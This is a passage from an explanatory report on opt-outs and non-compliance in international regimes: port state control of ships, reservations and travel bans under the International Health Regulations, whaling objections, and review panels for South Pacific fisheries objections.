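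**Ships of countries outside the treaty.** A flag state might try to protect its owners by not joining a convention, but the Paris members have agreed to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships of non-parties. Article 5(4) of MARPOL contains the same principle. Many countries have not joined MARPOL's air pollution annex, for instance, but their ships must still meet it to pass inspection, as Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* explains. The director of the Isle of Man's registry told SuperyachtNews in *No more favourable treatment* that without this clause, flag states could get around conventions "all around the world".

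The non-party owes nothing under the treaty, but its ships have to comply to use the port. However, each Paris authority enforces only the conventions its own state has joined and the amendments it has accepted, so a ship can escape a rule if neither its flag state nor the countries on its route have accepted it.

### Do inspections make up for lax flags?

In 2025 the Paris MoU authorities carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 60% of them, according to the MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and banned 19 ships. The table shows how much the results for individual flags vary over three years.

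| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

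The Paris MoU ranks every flag with at least 30 inspections in three years as White, Grey or Black. It compares the number of detentions with two limits:

- White if below Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))
- Black if above Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

Here N is the number of inspections, p is the tolerated detention rate of 7%, and z is 1.645, which sets the margin allowed for chance. Panama's 5,731 inspections give limits of 369 and 433. Its 338 detentions are below the lower limit, so it is on the White List. The tolerated rate is well above the actual average of about 4%, so a flag can be on the White List with a worse detention rate than average, as Panama is.

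Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for about a third of all inspections. Their ships' results were fairly close to the average, so open registries are not always lax. A large registry whose customers trade with Europe has a commercial reason to stay off the Black List. Panama removed ships from its registry and returned to the White List in 2026 after several years on the Grey List, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*.

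The worst flags seem to respond much less. The ten flags on the Black List accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions. Cameroon's detention rate rose from 26% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and Tanzania's from 25% to 28%. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015) reported that the 2014 rankings also had ten flags on the Black List. Inspectors can hold a ship in port until its fire doors are repaired, but they have not made these registries supervise their fleets.

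The quality of private surveyors varies just as widely. From 2023 to 2025, ships with certificates from DNV, a large Norwegian classification society, were inspected 18,350 times, and 26 of those inspections led to a detention for faults within DNV's responsibility. Ships with certificates from the small organisations that the Paris MoU groups as "Other" had 35 detentions for faults within those organisations' responsibility in 342 inspections.

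These rates don't measure the flag's effect alone, because inspectors look for risky ships and fleets differ. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%, so a registry full of general cargo ships will look worse even if it is equally strict. Comparing regions is even harder. The US Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a detention rate of 0.85% for that year, while IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives 9.07% for the Black Sea authorities.

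The Tokyo MoU credits inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships and points to a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate. That may be right, but ship design, navigation equipment and owners' practices also affect casualties. The detention rate in the Paris region was 2.99% in 2019 and has been near or above 4% since 2022. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the increase.

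### False flags and tankers that stay away

Port inspections work only on ships that call at the port. The Paris MoU warns that some ships outside legitimate oversight now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many tankers in the "shadow fleet", which carries Russian, Iranian and other oil in ways that avoid sanctions, can do this. A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, sail past Estonia, Finland and Denmark, and unload in India or China. Both countries belong to other regional inspection agreements, so the tanker may still be inspected there. The countries most exposed to a spill on the way have much less control over the tanker, because the law of the sea gives ships a right of innocent passage through territorial waters.

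Sanctions have weakened the threat of detention. By October 2025 the EU had closed its ports to 557 ships it linked to the shadow fleet. An owner whose ship cannot enter a port need not worry about failing an inspection there. The EU air safety list likewise had little effect on Russian airlines that Europe had already barred.

The rankings miss many of these ships as well. Shipping analysts have linked many shadow tankers to Gabon's registry, but the Paris authorities inspected only two Gabonese ships in 2025, too few to rank the flag. Panama's improved record is likewise little evidence of what happened to the tankers it removed from its registry, which could register under another flag or claim a fictitious one.

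Some ships sail under a false flag, meaning they claim registration in a country that never granted it, often with forged papers. No government has surveyed such a ship, and port officials who detain it have no flag state to hold responsible. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee noted that fraudulent registrations and certificates were increasing and developed guidance for handling suspected ships, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

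A ship flying a false flag also loses some legal protection. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the *Kiwala*, a sanctioned tanker that claimed Djibouti's flag without a valid registration, and held it for about two weeks until the crew corrected serious deficiencies. Stopping a tanker at sea takes naval vessels and can provoke the state whose oil is on board, so governments cannot do it as routinely as they inspect ships in port.

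## Public health: reservations and unreported departures under the International Health Regulations

Port officials can hold a substandard ship until its owner repairs it, but nobody has similar power over a government that closes its border contrary to international health advice or fails to disclose an outbreak.

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on diseases that may spread between countries. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the current version in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The earlier version covered only a few named diseases, so it did not require countries to report a new virus. The Regulations aim to control the spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade" (quoted in Resolve to Save Lives, *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*,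 2026).

The Regulations require a government to tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. In return, other governments must not respond with needless restrictions. Few states have formally opted out of any part of the Regulations, but many have departed from the limits on restrictions in practice, usually by being stricter than WHO advised and often without reporting it.

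### How the Regulations bind a state that does nothing

Under Articles 21 and 22 of WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. This is tacit acceptance, as in shipping, but under WHO's rules an amendment still binds the remaining members however many others reject it.

Article 59 of the Regulations gave states 18 months to reject them or enter a reservation, and the Regulations took effect 24 months after WHO notified members of their adoption. Under Article 61, a text does not enter into force for a state that rejects it in time. No member rejected the 2005 Regulations, which took effect on 15 June 2007. After South Sudan joined in 2013, they had 196 parties, including the Holy See and Liechtenstein, which are not WHO members.

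Such wide membership shows less commitment than it seems to, because governments could join by doing nothing. The Regulations require each state to maintain "core capacities", such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. By 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 states had told WHO that they had these capacities.

### The procedure for reservations

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the full text, including Article 62, which sets out how other states can respond to a reservation:

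1. The state notifies WHO of its reservation and should give reasons. The reservation must be compatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. Rejecting part of the Regulations counts as a reservation.
2. WHO's director-general asks the other states to report any objection within six months.
3. If fewer than a third object, the reservation stands, and the Regulations enter into force for the reserving state subject to it.
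4. If a third or more object, the director-general invites the state to consider withdrawing the reservation within three months.
5. If the state refuses, the reservation goes to the assembly. The state can first ask for an expert committee's view of its practical effect. A majority of the assembly can then reject the reservation as incompatible, in which case the Regulations do not enter into force for that state until it withdraws the reservation.

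The general law of reservations leaves each state to judge for itself whether a reservation is compatible with a treaty, so a collective decision is an improvement. But in 2007, about 65 governments would have had to object to start that process. The final penalty, keeping the state out of the Regulations, is also awkward because a state outside the Regulations has no duty under them to report outbreaks. The other members might well prefer to accept a bad reservation than to lose the state as a party.

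### The American and Indian reservations

Only the United States and India entered reservations that clearly changed their duties. The texts are in the *International Health Regulations (2005)* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

The US reservation concerned federalism. Where core capacities fell under the legal authority of the American states, the federal government promised only to bring the obligation to their notice "with a favorable recommendation". If a state legislature refused to pay for disease surveillance, the federal government would still have done what it promised. Without the reservation, the United States could not have cited its constitution to excuse a breach.

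The United States also attached three "understandings". The first broadened the duty to report by interpreting it to cover accidental and deliberate releases of biological, chemical and radioactive material. The second concerned a duty to tell WHO, "as far as practicable", about health risks seen abroad. The United States said it would not consider a notification practicable if notifying WHO undermined the operations of its armed forces. The third stated that private individuals could not enforce the Regulations in court.

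Iran was the only state to object. It argued that the reservation let American states exempt themselves from the core of the Regulations, and that most governments had already rejected the military exclusion during the negotiations. Its first argument was reasonable, because core capacities are much of what the Regulations require. The reservation did limited harm at the time, since the United States already had some of the world's best public health laboratories. One objection was far below the threshold for blocking the reservation, and the Regulations took effect for the United States on 18 July 2007, about a month late.

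India's reservation was stricter than the common rule. India kept the right to treat a whole country as infected whenever that country notified a case of yellow fever, until there was "definite evidence" that the infection was gone. A traveller from a Brazilian city thousands of kilometres from the nearest case could face the same restrictions as one from the affected district. India also kept its existing quarantine and vaccination requirements. It has the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever but no history of the disease, so an imported case could do serious harm. No state objected, and the Regulations took effect for India on 8 August 2007.

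Greece made the only other formal objection that Verdragenbank records. Türkiye had said it would take its own shipping rules for the Turkish Straits into account when applying the Regulations. Greece replied that this could let Türkiye apply the Regulations there "as it sees fit". Türkiye called its statement a factual one, and the two governments spent most of their exchange on navigation law.

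### When a state may be stricter than WHO advises

During an international emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, which may cover travel. They are not binding. A state that exceeds them does not breach the Regulations just by doing so, because Article 43 allows additional health measures on several conditions:

- The state must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO advice.
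- The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would give the protection the state wants.
- If the measure significantly interferes with international traffic, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. Significant interference generally means refusing entry or departure, or delaying it by more than 24 hours.
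- The state must review such a measure within three months.

WHO can ask a government to reconsider a measure but cannot overrule it. A state harmed by the measure can ask for consultations, but arbitration requires both sides' consent.

*A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the second condition also incorporates human rights, so a government should choose the least intrusive effective measure. Governments will often disagree about what counts as effective. Compliance with the duty to report is much easier to judge, because it depends on whether WHO received a notice within 48 hours.

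### Travel bans in the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014. It advised affected countries to screen departing travellers and to stop people with suspected Ebola, and their contacts, from travelling. It advised against general travel bans.

Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched for the entry rules of all 196 parties between 9 March and 8 April 2015. They looked first at official websites, then at travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies when the results were unclear. They found usable information for 187 states, and about two-thirds of it came mainly from government sites.

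| Policy towards foreigners arriving from countries with widespread Ebola | States | Share of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned entry | 43 | 23.0% |
| Required a medical certificate | 8 | 4.3% |
| Imposed quarantine | 6 | 3.2% |
| Other substantial restriction | 1 | 0.5% |
| Total exceeding or disregarding WHO's advice | 58 | 31.0% |

Bans were most common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and in WHO's African region (18 of 44). Only one of 53 states in the European region had a ban. Ten high-income countries were among those that banned entry. Australia stopped processing visa applications from affected countries but denied that this was a travel ban.

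Some of the measures had little scientific basis. Afghanistan required visitors to have a doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. But symptoms can take 21 days to appear, and a test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, so a doctor could in good faith certify an infected traveller. Iraq required a certificate from most travellers but exempted diplomats, although they can also catch Ebola.

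The 58 states may not all have breached the Regulations, since Article 43 might have justified some of their measures. Rhymer and Speare did not examine whether governments had reported the measures to WHO, or how border officials applied them. They also collected their data about seven months after the declaration, when some countries had relaxed their rules, so the number of states with restrictions at the peak was probably higher. They concluded that the lack of clear consequences for ignoring the advice was a weakness of the Regulations. WHO had relied on peer pressure and the threat of reputational damage, which evidently did not deter many governments.

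### Border closures during COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restricting travel or trade. About a week later, it had learned of travel restrictions in 72 states, partly through official statements and the press. Only 23 of those states had reported them to WHO. The rest, more than two-thirds, had not yet met the simplest condition of Article 43, which is to report within 48 hours, although a few may still have had time to do so. By 27 February, 38 states had reported measures that significantly interfered with traffic.

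The UN's tourism agency found that by 20 April 2020 all 217 destinations it tracked had some travel restriction, and 45% had wholly or partly closed their borders to tourists. The early reporting figures cannot be extrapolated to this later period, when new rules appeared almost daily and governments often replaced them within weeks.

In May 2021, WHO's own review committee reported that it considered most of the Regulations sound and put more of the blame on states for failing to follow them, especially in preparing for outbreaks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported the same month, thought the Regulations themselves held back rapid action. If the panel was right, better compliance alone would not have been enough to allow rapid action.

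Governments may also have been right to exceed WHO's advice. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders early and had very few COVID-19 deaths in the first two years. Both are island countries and combined the closures with strict controls at home, so other countries might not have had the same success. Völkerrechtsblog cites studies of past outbreaks which found that travel restrictions delayed a disease's spread but did not prevent it, and worked poorly without testing and contact tracing. A delay can still save many lives if a government uses it to prepare hospitals or wait for a vaccine.

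None of this excuses a failure to report. If governments had promptly explained their closures, WHO could have compared their reasons and results, and revised its advice if the stricter countries were doing better.

### The amendments of 2022 and 2024

WHO members have since amended the Regulations twice. The 2022 amendments, which were procedural, shortened the period for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10, and the period before those amendments take effect from 24 months to 12. The 2022 amendments were due to take effect on 31 May 2024 (WHO, 2022). Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected them. New Zealand's incoming government wanted time to check them against the national interest. Because a state can withdraw a rejection later, a cautious government has reason to reject first and decide afterwards, especially when the deadline is shorter.

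The assembly adopted broader amendments on 1 June 2024. They created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", a mechanism for coordinating finance, and a committee of all the parties to support implementation. They did not give WHO power to overrule national travel measures. A proposal in WHO's *Reference document* (2023) would have required a state to change or lift an excessive measure within two weeks of a WHO recommendation, but governments left it out of the final text.

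The new committee was due to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference described its work as collaboration and "peer-learning" on subjects including border measures. In *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) objected that the draft gave governments too little oversight of WHO's own work, including its duty to help countries obtain medical products. With or without that oversight, the committee would share experience rather than punish states that failed to report.

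The United States had supported these amendments under the Biden administration, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* describes, and had proposed its own in 2022. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the Trump administration rejected the 2024 text, saying it would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This was a misreading, because WHO's recommendations remained non-binding. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments, likewise citing national sovereignty.

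The United States left WHO altogether on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice.

Members now have different versions of the Regulations:

| State | Version that applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most parties | The 2005 Regulations with the 2022 and 2024 amendments, since 19 September 2025 |
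| States that rejected only the 2024 amendments and have not withdrawn the rejection | The Regulations with the 2022 amendments |
| Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, unless they have withdrawn their 2022 rejections | The Regulations without the 2022 amendments. The 2024 amendments apply from 19 September 2026 to any of the four that did not reject them |
| United States | Not the 2024 amendments. Lawyers can dispute whether the older text still applies |

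The four states that rejected the 2022 amendments, which were purely procedural, kept the older, longer timetable for responding to later ones. They therefore had until 19 March 2026 to respond to the next set (WHO, 2024), which gave them eight more months to consider substantive changes.

It is less clear whether the Regulations still bind the United States after its withdrawal from WHO. They bound the country because it was a WHO member, which suggests that its duties ended when it left. But Article 64 lets non-members be parties, and no article covers a member that leaves. The Trump administration said in July 2025 that the new amendments would bind the country regardless of its withdrawal unless it rejected them, which implies that leaving WHO might not end every duty under the Regulations.

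### Ebola again in 2026

These uncertainties soon mattered. On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. By 22 May Uganda had reported two confirmed cases, both linked to Congo, and knew of no further spread from either. WHO advised other states not to suspend flights or refuse entry, and asked them to report any travel measure (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

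The United States nevertheless barred non-citizens who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, although WHO did not list South Sudan among the countries with detected cases. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked the decision to the football World Cup. According to Völkerrechtsblog, such blanket measures are hard to reconcile with Article 43. That argument is stronger against Canada, since the United States can reply that it is no longer a party.

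A few countries' rules also affected travel elsewhere. The EU's Health Security Committee judged that even screening passengers arriving from Congo and Uganda was unnecessary. But according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026), the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because other countries had restricted people who had recently passed through the airport, including KLM's crews.

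In June, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on a visit to Kampala that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the disease (allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026)). In July, the African Union's health agency also cited Uganda's transparency when it formally asked the United States to lift its measures, allAfrica reported. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended Uganda for controlling the disease quickly, with no new cases since 16 July. In October, an opposition leader asked Uganda's parliament why Ugandans still faced travel bans abroad when the country was now free of Ebola, allAfrica reported.

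Foreign governments did have reason to be cautious. The government's chief whip, a former health minister, pointed to continuing transmission in Congo and to people crossing the border. By 17 November the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). Uganda had itself limited travel from Congo, and Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been there in the previous 30 days, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in the spring. But a country that loses flights and tourists after an honest report has the same losses whether other countries meant to punish the report or just feared the disease.

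### Does the threat of bans discourage reporting?

Suppose a government discovers an outbreak that has a 70% chance of dying out on its own. If it reports the outbreak, foreign help will certainly stop it, but travel bans will cost the country $500 million. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance of an epidemic that costs the country $1 billion and its neighbours $5 billion.

- The government's expected loss from silence is 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million.
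- Everyone's combined expected loss from silence is 0.3 × $6 billion = $1.8 billion.

A government that considers only its own losses will not report, although reporting would be much better overall. If the bans cost it only $200 million, it would report.

According to *Learning from Ebola Virus*, the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone gave WHO falsely low case numbers for months in 2014 to avoid travel and trade restrictions. WHO's representatives in those countries also played down the epidemic. Weak laboratories and surveillance would also have produced low counts, so fear of restrictions was probably not the only cause.

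South Africa's experience in November 2021 shows more clearly how a country can be harmed for reporting openly. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and the government reported it promptly. Within days, 56 countries had introduced travel measures to delay the variant, many of them bans on flights from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in a sample taken before South Africa's announcement. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for its ability to detect variants quickly.

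Yet South Africa did report, as Uganda did in 2026. Governments have other reasons to report, such as getting help early and keeping their citizens' trust. Concealment is also risky, because WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them within 24 hours. No one knows how often fear of bans delays a report, because successful concealment leaves no record.

One proposed remedy is to pay countries for reporting outbreaks early, and Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* suggests a new funding mechanism for this. In its hypothetical example, $250 million in compensation would reduce the net cost of reporting to $250 million, less than the cost of not reporting. Actual losses are harder to calculate, and payment would have to be quick and reliable enough for governments to count on it when deciding whether to report.

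## Whaling and fisheries: objecting to a binding rule

Most governments that closed their borders against WHO's advice did so without any formal opt-out. The whaling treaty has a formal opt-out, and the countries that killed the most whales used it openly.

The treaty, signed in Washington in December 1946, set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Its binding rules on catch limits, seasons and protected species are in an annex called the Schedule. Under Article III of the *1946 Whaling Convention*, each member government has one vote, and the IWC can amend the Schedule if three-quarters of those voting agree. Article V lets a government escape an amendment:

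1. The IWC notifies every government of the amendment, which takes effect after 90 days if nobody objects.
2. If any government objects in that time, the amendment takes effect for nobody for another 90 days, and other governments may object too.
3. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected. An objector stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

In 1951, for example, Australia objected to one clause on sperm whales. The IWC's notice, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, records that the other amendments came into force on 18 November, while the sperm whale clause did not take effect until 20 February 1952.

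The extra 90 days give other governments time to object too, because a fleet that obeys a catch limit will lose whales to a rival fleet that is exempt from it.

A government does not have to give reasons for an objection or adopt a limit of its own, and the IWC cannot overrule the objection. Shipping uses a similar form of tacit acceptance, but a state that objects to a shipping rule risks having other countries refuse its ships' certificates. The whaling convention has no comparable penalty.

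### The 1982 moratorium

On 23 July 1982 the IWC voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure needed 24 votes to pass. Many of the countries in favour had no whaling industry. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union then objected. Peru withdrew its objection within a year. Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object, and Brazil and South Korea did not object either.

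At first the moratorium had little effect on the main whaling fleets. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations Since the IWC Whaling Moratorium* (2007) counts 6,361 whales killed in 1986/87, excluding hunts by indigenous communities. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 6,176 of them, or 97%, under their objections. Iceland killed 116 and South Korea 69 under scientific permits. Article VIII allows any government to issue such permits to its own whalers, so a country that had missed its chance to object could still continue some whaling.

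### American sanctions and Japan's retreat

The convention imposed no penalty for objecting, but American law did. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the president may ban fish imports from a country if the US government certifies that its nationals are undermining an international conservation programme. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979, a country certified for whaling would automatically lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters.

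Japan's fishing allocation was worth far more than its whaling industry. In November 1984, Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, but the Supreme Court ruled for the US government in 1986 by five votes to four. Japan's withdrawal of its objection took effect in stages between May 1987 and April 1988.

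The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and Norway in 1986. The Soviet Union stopped its Antarctic commercial hunt after the 1986/87 season and Norway stopped commercial whaling after 1987, but neither country withdrew its objection.

The pressure did not last. Japan began killing Antarctic minke whales under scientific permits in the 1987/88 season. The United States certified Japan and cut off its fishing rights, but American boats were by then taking over the fishery, so there was little left to withhold. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the United States certified it again but imposed no trade sanctions.

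### Iceland's return and Japan's exit

Iceland left the IWC in 1992. Rejoining without a reservation would have bound it to the moratorium, because the period for objecting had ended in 1983. It therefore applied to return with a reservation.

The reservation needed the IWC's acceptance, which it first refused, then granted when it admitted Iceland by 19 votes to 18 in October 2002. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on a new management scheme were making progress. More than a dozen governments objected to the reservation. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, notes that Iceland has relied on the reservation to set commercial quotas since 2006.

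This set an awkward precedent, because the deadline for objecting has little effect if a member can leave and come back with a reservation. The only safeguard is the IWC's power to refuse, which failed by one vote in this case.

Japan could not revive the objection it had withdrawn, so it relied on scientific permits to keep whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its main Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan revised the programme and continued whaling. In September 2018 it asked the IWC to allow limited commercial hunting of plentiful species, but lost the vote 41 to 27. That December it gave notice that it would leave the IWC.

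Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission took effect on 30 June 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day. But the exit benefited whales in the Antarctic, because Japan confined the new hunt to its own waters and ended the Antarctic one, in which it had been killing about 333 minke whales a season.

### What happened to the catch

| Period | Whales killed, excluding indigenous hunts | Legal basis |
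|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | More than 10,000 a year | Mostly within IWC catch limits |
| 1986/87 | 6,361 | 6,176 under objection, 185 under scientific permits |
| 2023 | 844 | 550 under objection or reservation, or as infractions, and 294 by countries outside the IWC |

According to Statista, the total catch in 2023, including indigenous hunts, was 1,213 whales, down from 6,718 in 1986. Norway and Japan took nearly all of the commercial catch that year. Norway killed a little over 400 minke whales in 2024 and again in 2025.

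Iceland resumed its hunt in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026), after two summers without hunting fin whales. But the government plans to submit a bill in February that could ban whaling, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

### Did the objections defeat the moratorium?

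The case that they did is that the moratorium targeted a few whaling countries, and the most important of them exempted themselves. Norway has hunted commercially every year since 1993 without breaching the convention. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), another campaign group, reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, although that total includes scientific whaling and Japan's catch after it left the convention.

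On the other hand, the yearly catch in 2023 was 87% lower than in 1986/87. The convention explains only part of the fall. The catch fell most steeply in 1987 and 1988, when the threat of American sanctions was strongest. People have also lost interest in whale meat. In 2023 Norway's whalers caught 507 of the 1,000 minke whales their government allowed. But the moratorium did help the Americans apply pressure, because the Pelly Amendment applies only if a country can be accused of undermining an international programme. An agreed limit of zero also made it obvious what a country had to do to avoid sanctions.

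The right to object seems to have kept countries in the IWC. Norway and Russia kept their objections, and neither has left since the moratorium. Iceland, which never objected, and Japan, which withdrew its objection, both left. Four countries are too few to prove this, and Japan stayed for three decades after withdrawing its objection, largely because scientific permits let it continue whaling.

Norway's membership has some practical value because Norway reports its catch to the IWC and sets quotas with a version of a method the IWC's scientists developed. Its whalers kill well under 1% of the north-east Atlantic minke whales each year, so the exemption does little harm to the population. A hunt for a rare species would do more harm.

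Secret violations did far more damage than open objections. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that they never reported to the IWC, including protected species. Russian scientists revealed this only in the 1990s. The Soviet Union could legally object to limits it disliked, but it often accepted them on paper and falsified its figures. The fraud declined sharply after the IWC began putting foreign observers on whaling ships in 1972.

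### A narrower right to object

An unrestricted right to object can be more disruptive in a fishery, where countries divide a fixed total catch. In 1995 the fisheries body for the north-west Atlantic set a limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the EU 3,400. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Within days Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas.

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose treaty took effect in August 2012, allows objections on much stricter terms. Its commission of member governments decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a three-quarters majority.

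| | Whaling convention | South Pacific convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 90 days, extended by another 90 if anyone objects | 60 days |
| Permitted grounds | Any | The decision unjustifiably discriminates against the objector, or conflicts with the convention or related law of the sea |
| Duty to adopt another measure | None | The objector must adopt one that is "equivalent in effect" and starts on the same date |
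| Review | None | An independent panel |

The panel normally has three members. The objecting state appoints one, the commission's chair appoints another, and the two sides agree on the third. The panel decides whether the objection is justified and whether the state's alternative is equivalent, and it can recommend changes. Any parts of the decision that the state has not objected to remain binding. Reviews are quick because a slow ruling would come after the fishing season. In both Russian cases, the panel ruled 45 days after it was formed.

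SPRFMO's page *Article 17* lists three objections in all, by Russia in 2013, Ecuador in 2018 and Russia again in 2023. All three were about Chilean jack mackerel.

### Russia's first objection

Catches of jack mackerel had peaked at five million tonnes in 1995, and by the end of 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 3% of its unfished level. In 2013 the commission limited the total catch to 360,000 tonnes and divided it in proportion to what each member had caught in 2010.

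Russia said it had caught 41,315 tonnes that year, all with one ship, the *Lafayette*. But French inspectors who boarded the ship in Tahiti in January 2010 had found no fishing gear, and they later described it as a converted oil tanker. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian vessels transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette* in 2010. The commission declined to count the disputed catch, which left Russia with no quota. Russia objected and gave itself 19,944 tonnes.

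In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), the panel found that giving Russia no share of the catch was unjustifiable discrimination, since Russia had fished for jack mackerel for many years. But it held that Russia's self-awarded quota was not equivalent to the commission's decision, because the fish would in practice come out of other countries' shares. It recommended that Russian vessels fish only if the year's total catch seemed likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and stop once the total reached that level.

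This condition protected the stock and the other countries' quotas. It was also easy to meet, since a fleet could comply by staying at home. Russia later received a regular share of the catch, which was 3.68% before a new division in 2017.

### Ecuador loses its case but gains a larger quota

Ecuador's share for 2018 was 0.24%, a little over 1,000 tonnes. It wanted 6,500 tonnes, which it said was the minimum needed to keep a single vessel in business. After an earthquake in 2016, Ecuador had missed the 2017 meeting that fixed the shares for several years.

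The panel rejected Ecuador's objection on every ground, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* of June 2018. The panel found that the commission had wide discretion over quotas and had considered Ecuador's late requests. It also found that Ecuador's alternative was not equivalent. Ecuador proposed to take the extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes that the commission had set aside for catches in Peru's and Ecuador's own coastal waters. Using it on the high seas could have raised the total catch.

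The panel also suggested ways for the commission to help Ecuador, such as making it easier to transfer unused quota. Ecuador did not object again. By 2023 its quota was 12,570 tonnes, although this also covered its own waters. Ecuador transferred 12,070 tonnes of that to other members, so the larger quota had not yet produced the fishing industry it said it wanted.

### Russia's second objection

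By 2023 the stock had recovered enough for the commission to set a limit of 981,833 tonnes. The commission also gave Chile a larger share, admitted three new countries and cut most other members' percentages by about 7.9%. The decision passed by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against. Russia's quota still rose from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes, but Russia objected to its smaller percentage and set itself a quota of 35,452 tonnes. China also objected, then withdrew its objection.

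The panel rejected Russia's argument that the commission could not cut a member's share without that member's consent. If that were right, no share could ever change. But the panel did find discrimination in the procedure (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2023). The commission had spent five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years, and had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and others in a similar position. Three of the six members with significant catches had voted against the decision.

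The panel recommended a limit of 33,974 tonnes, a 15% increase on Russia's 2022 quota and about halfway between the two sides' figures. Russia appears to have complied. SPRFMO's *Implementation Report* lists Russia's entitlement as 33,974 tonnes, plus 10,000 transferred from another member, for a total of 43,974. Russia reported a 2023 catch of 43,373.7 tonnes in its annual report to SPRFMO, though the *Lafayette* affair is a reason for some caution about that figure.

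### What the panels could not settle

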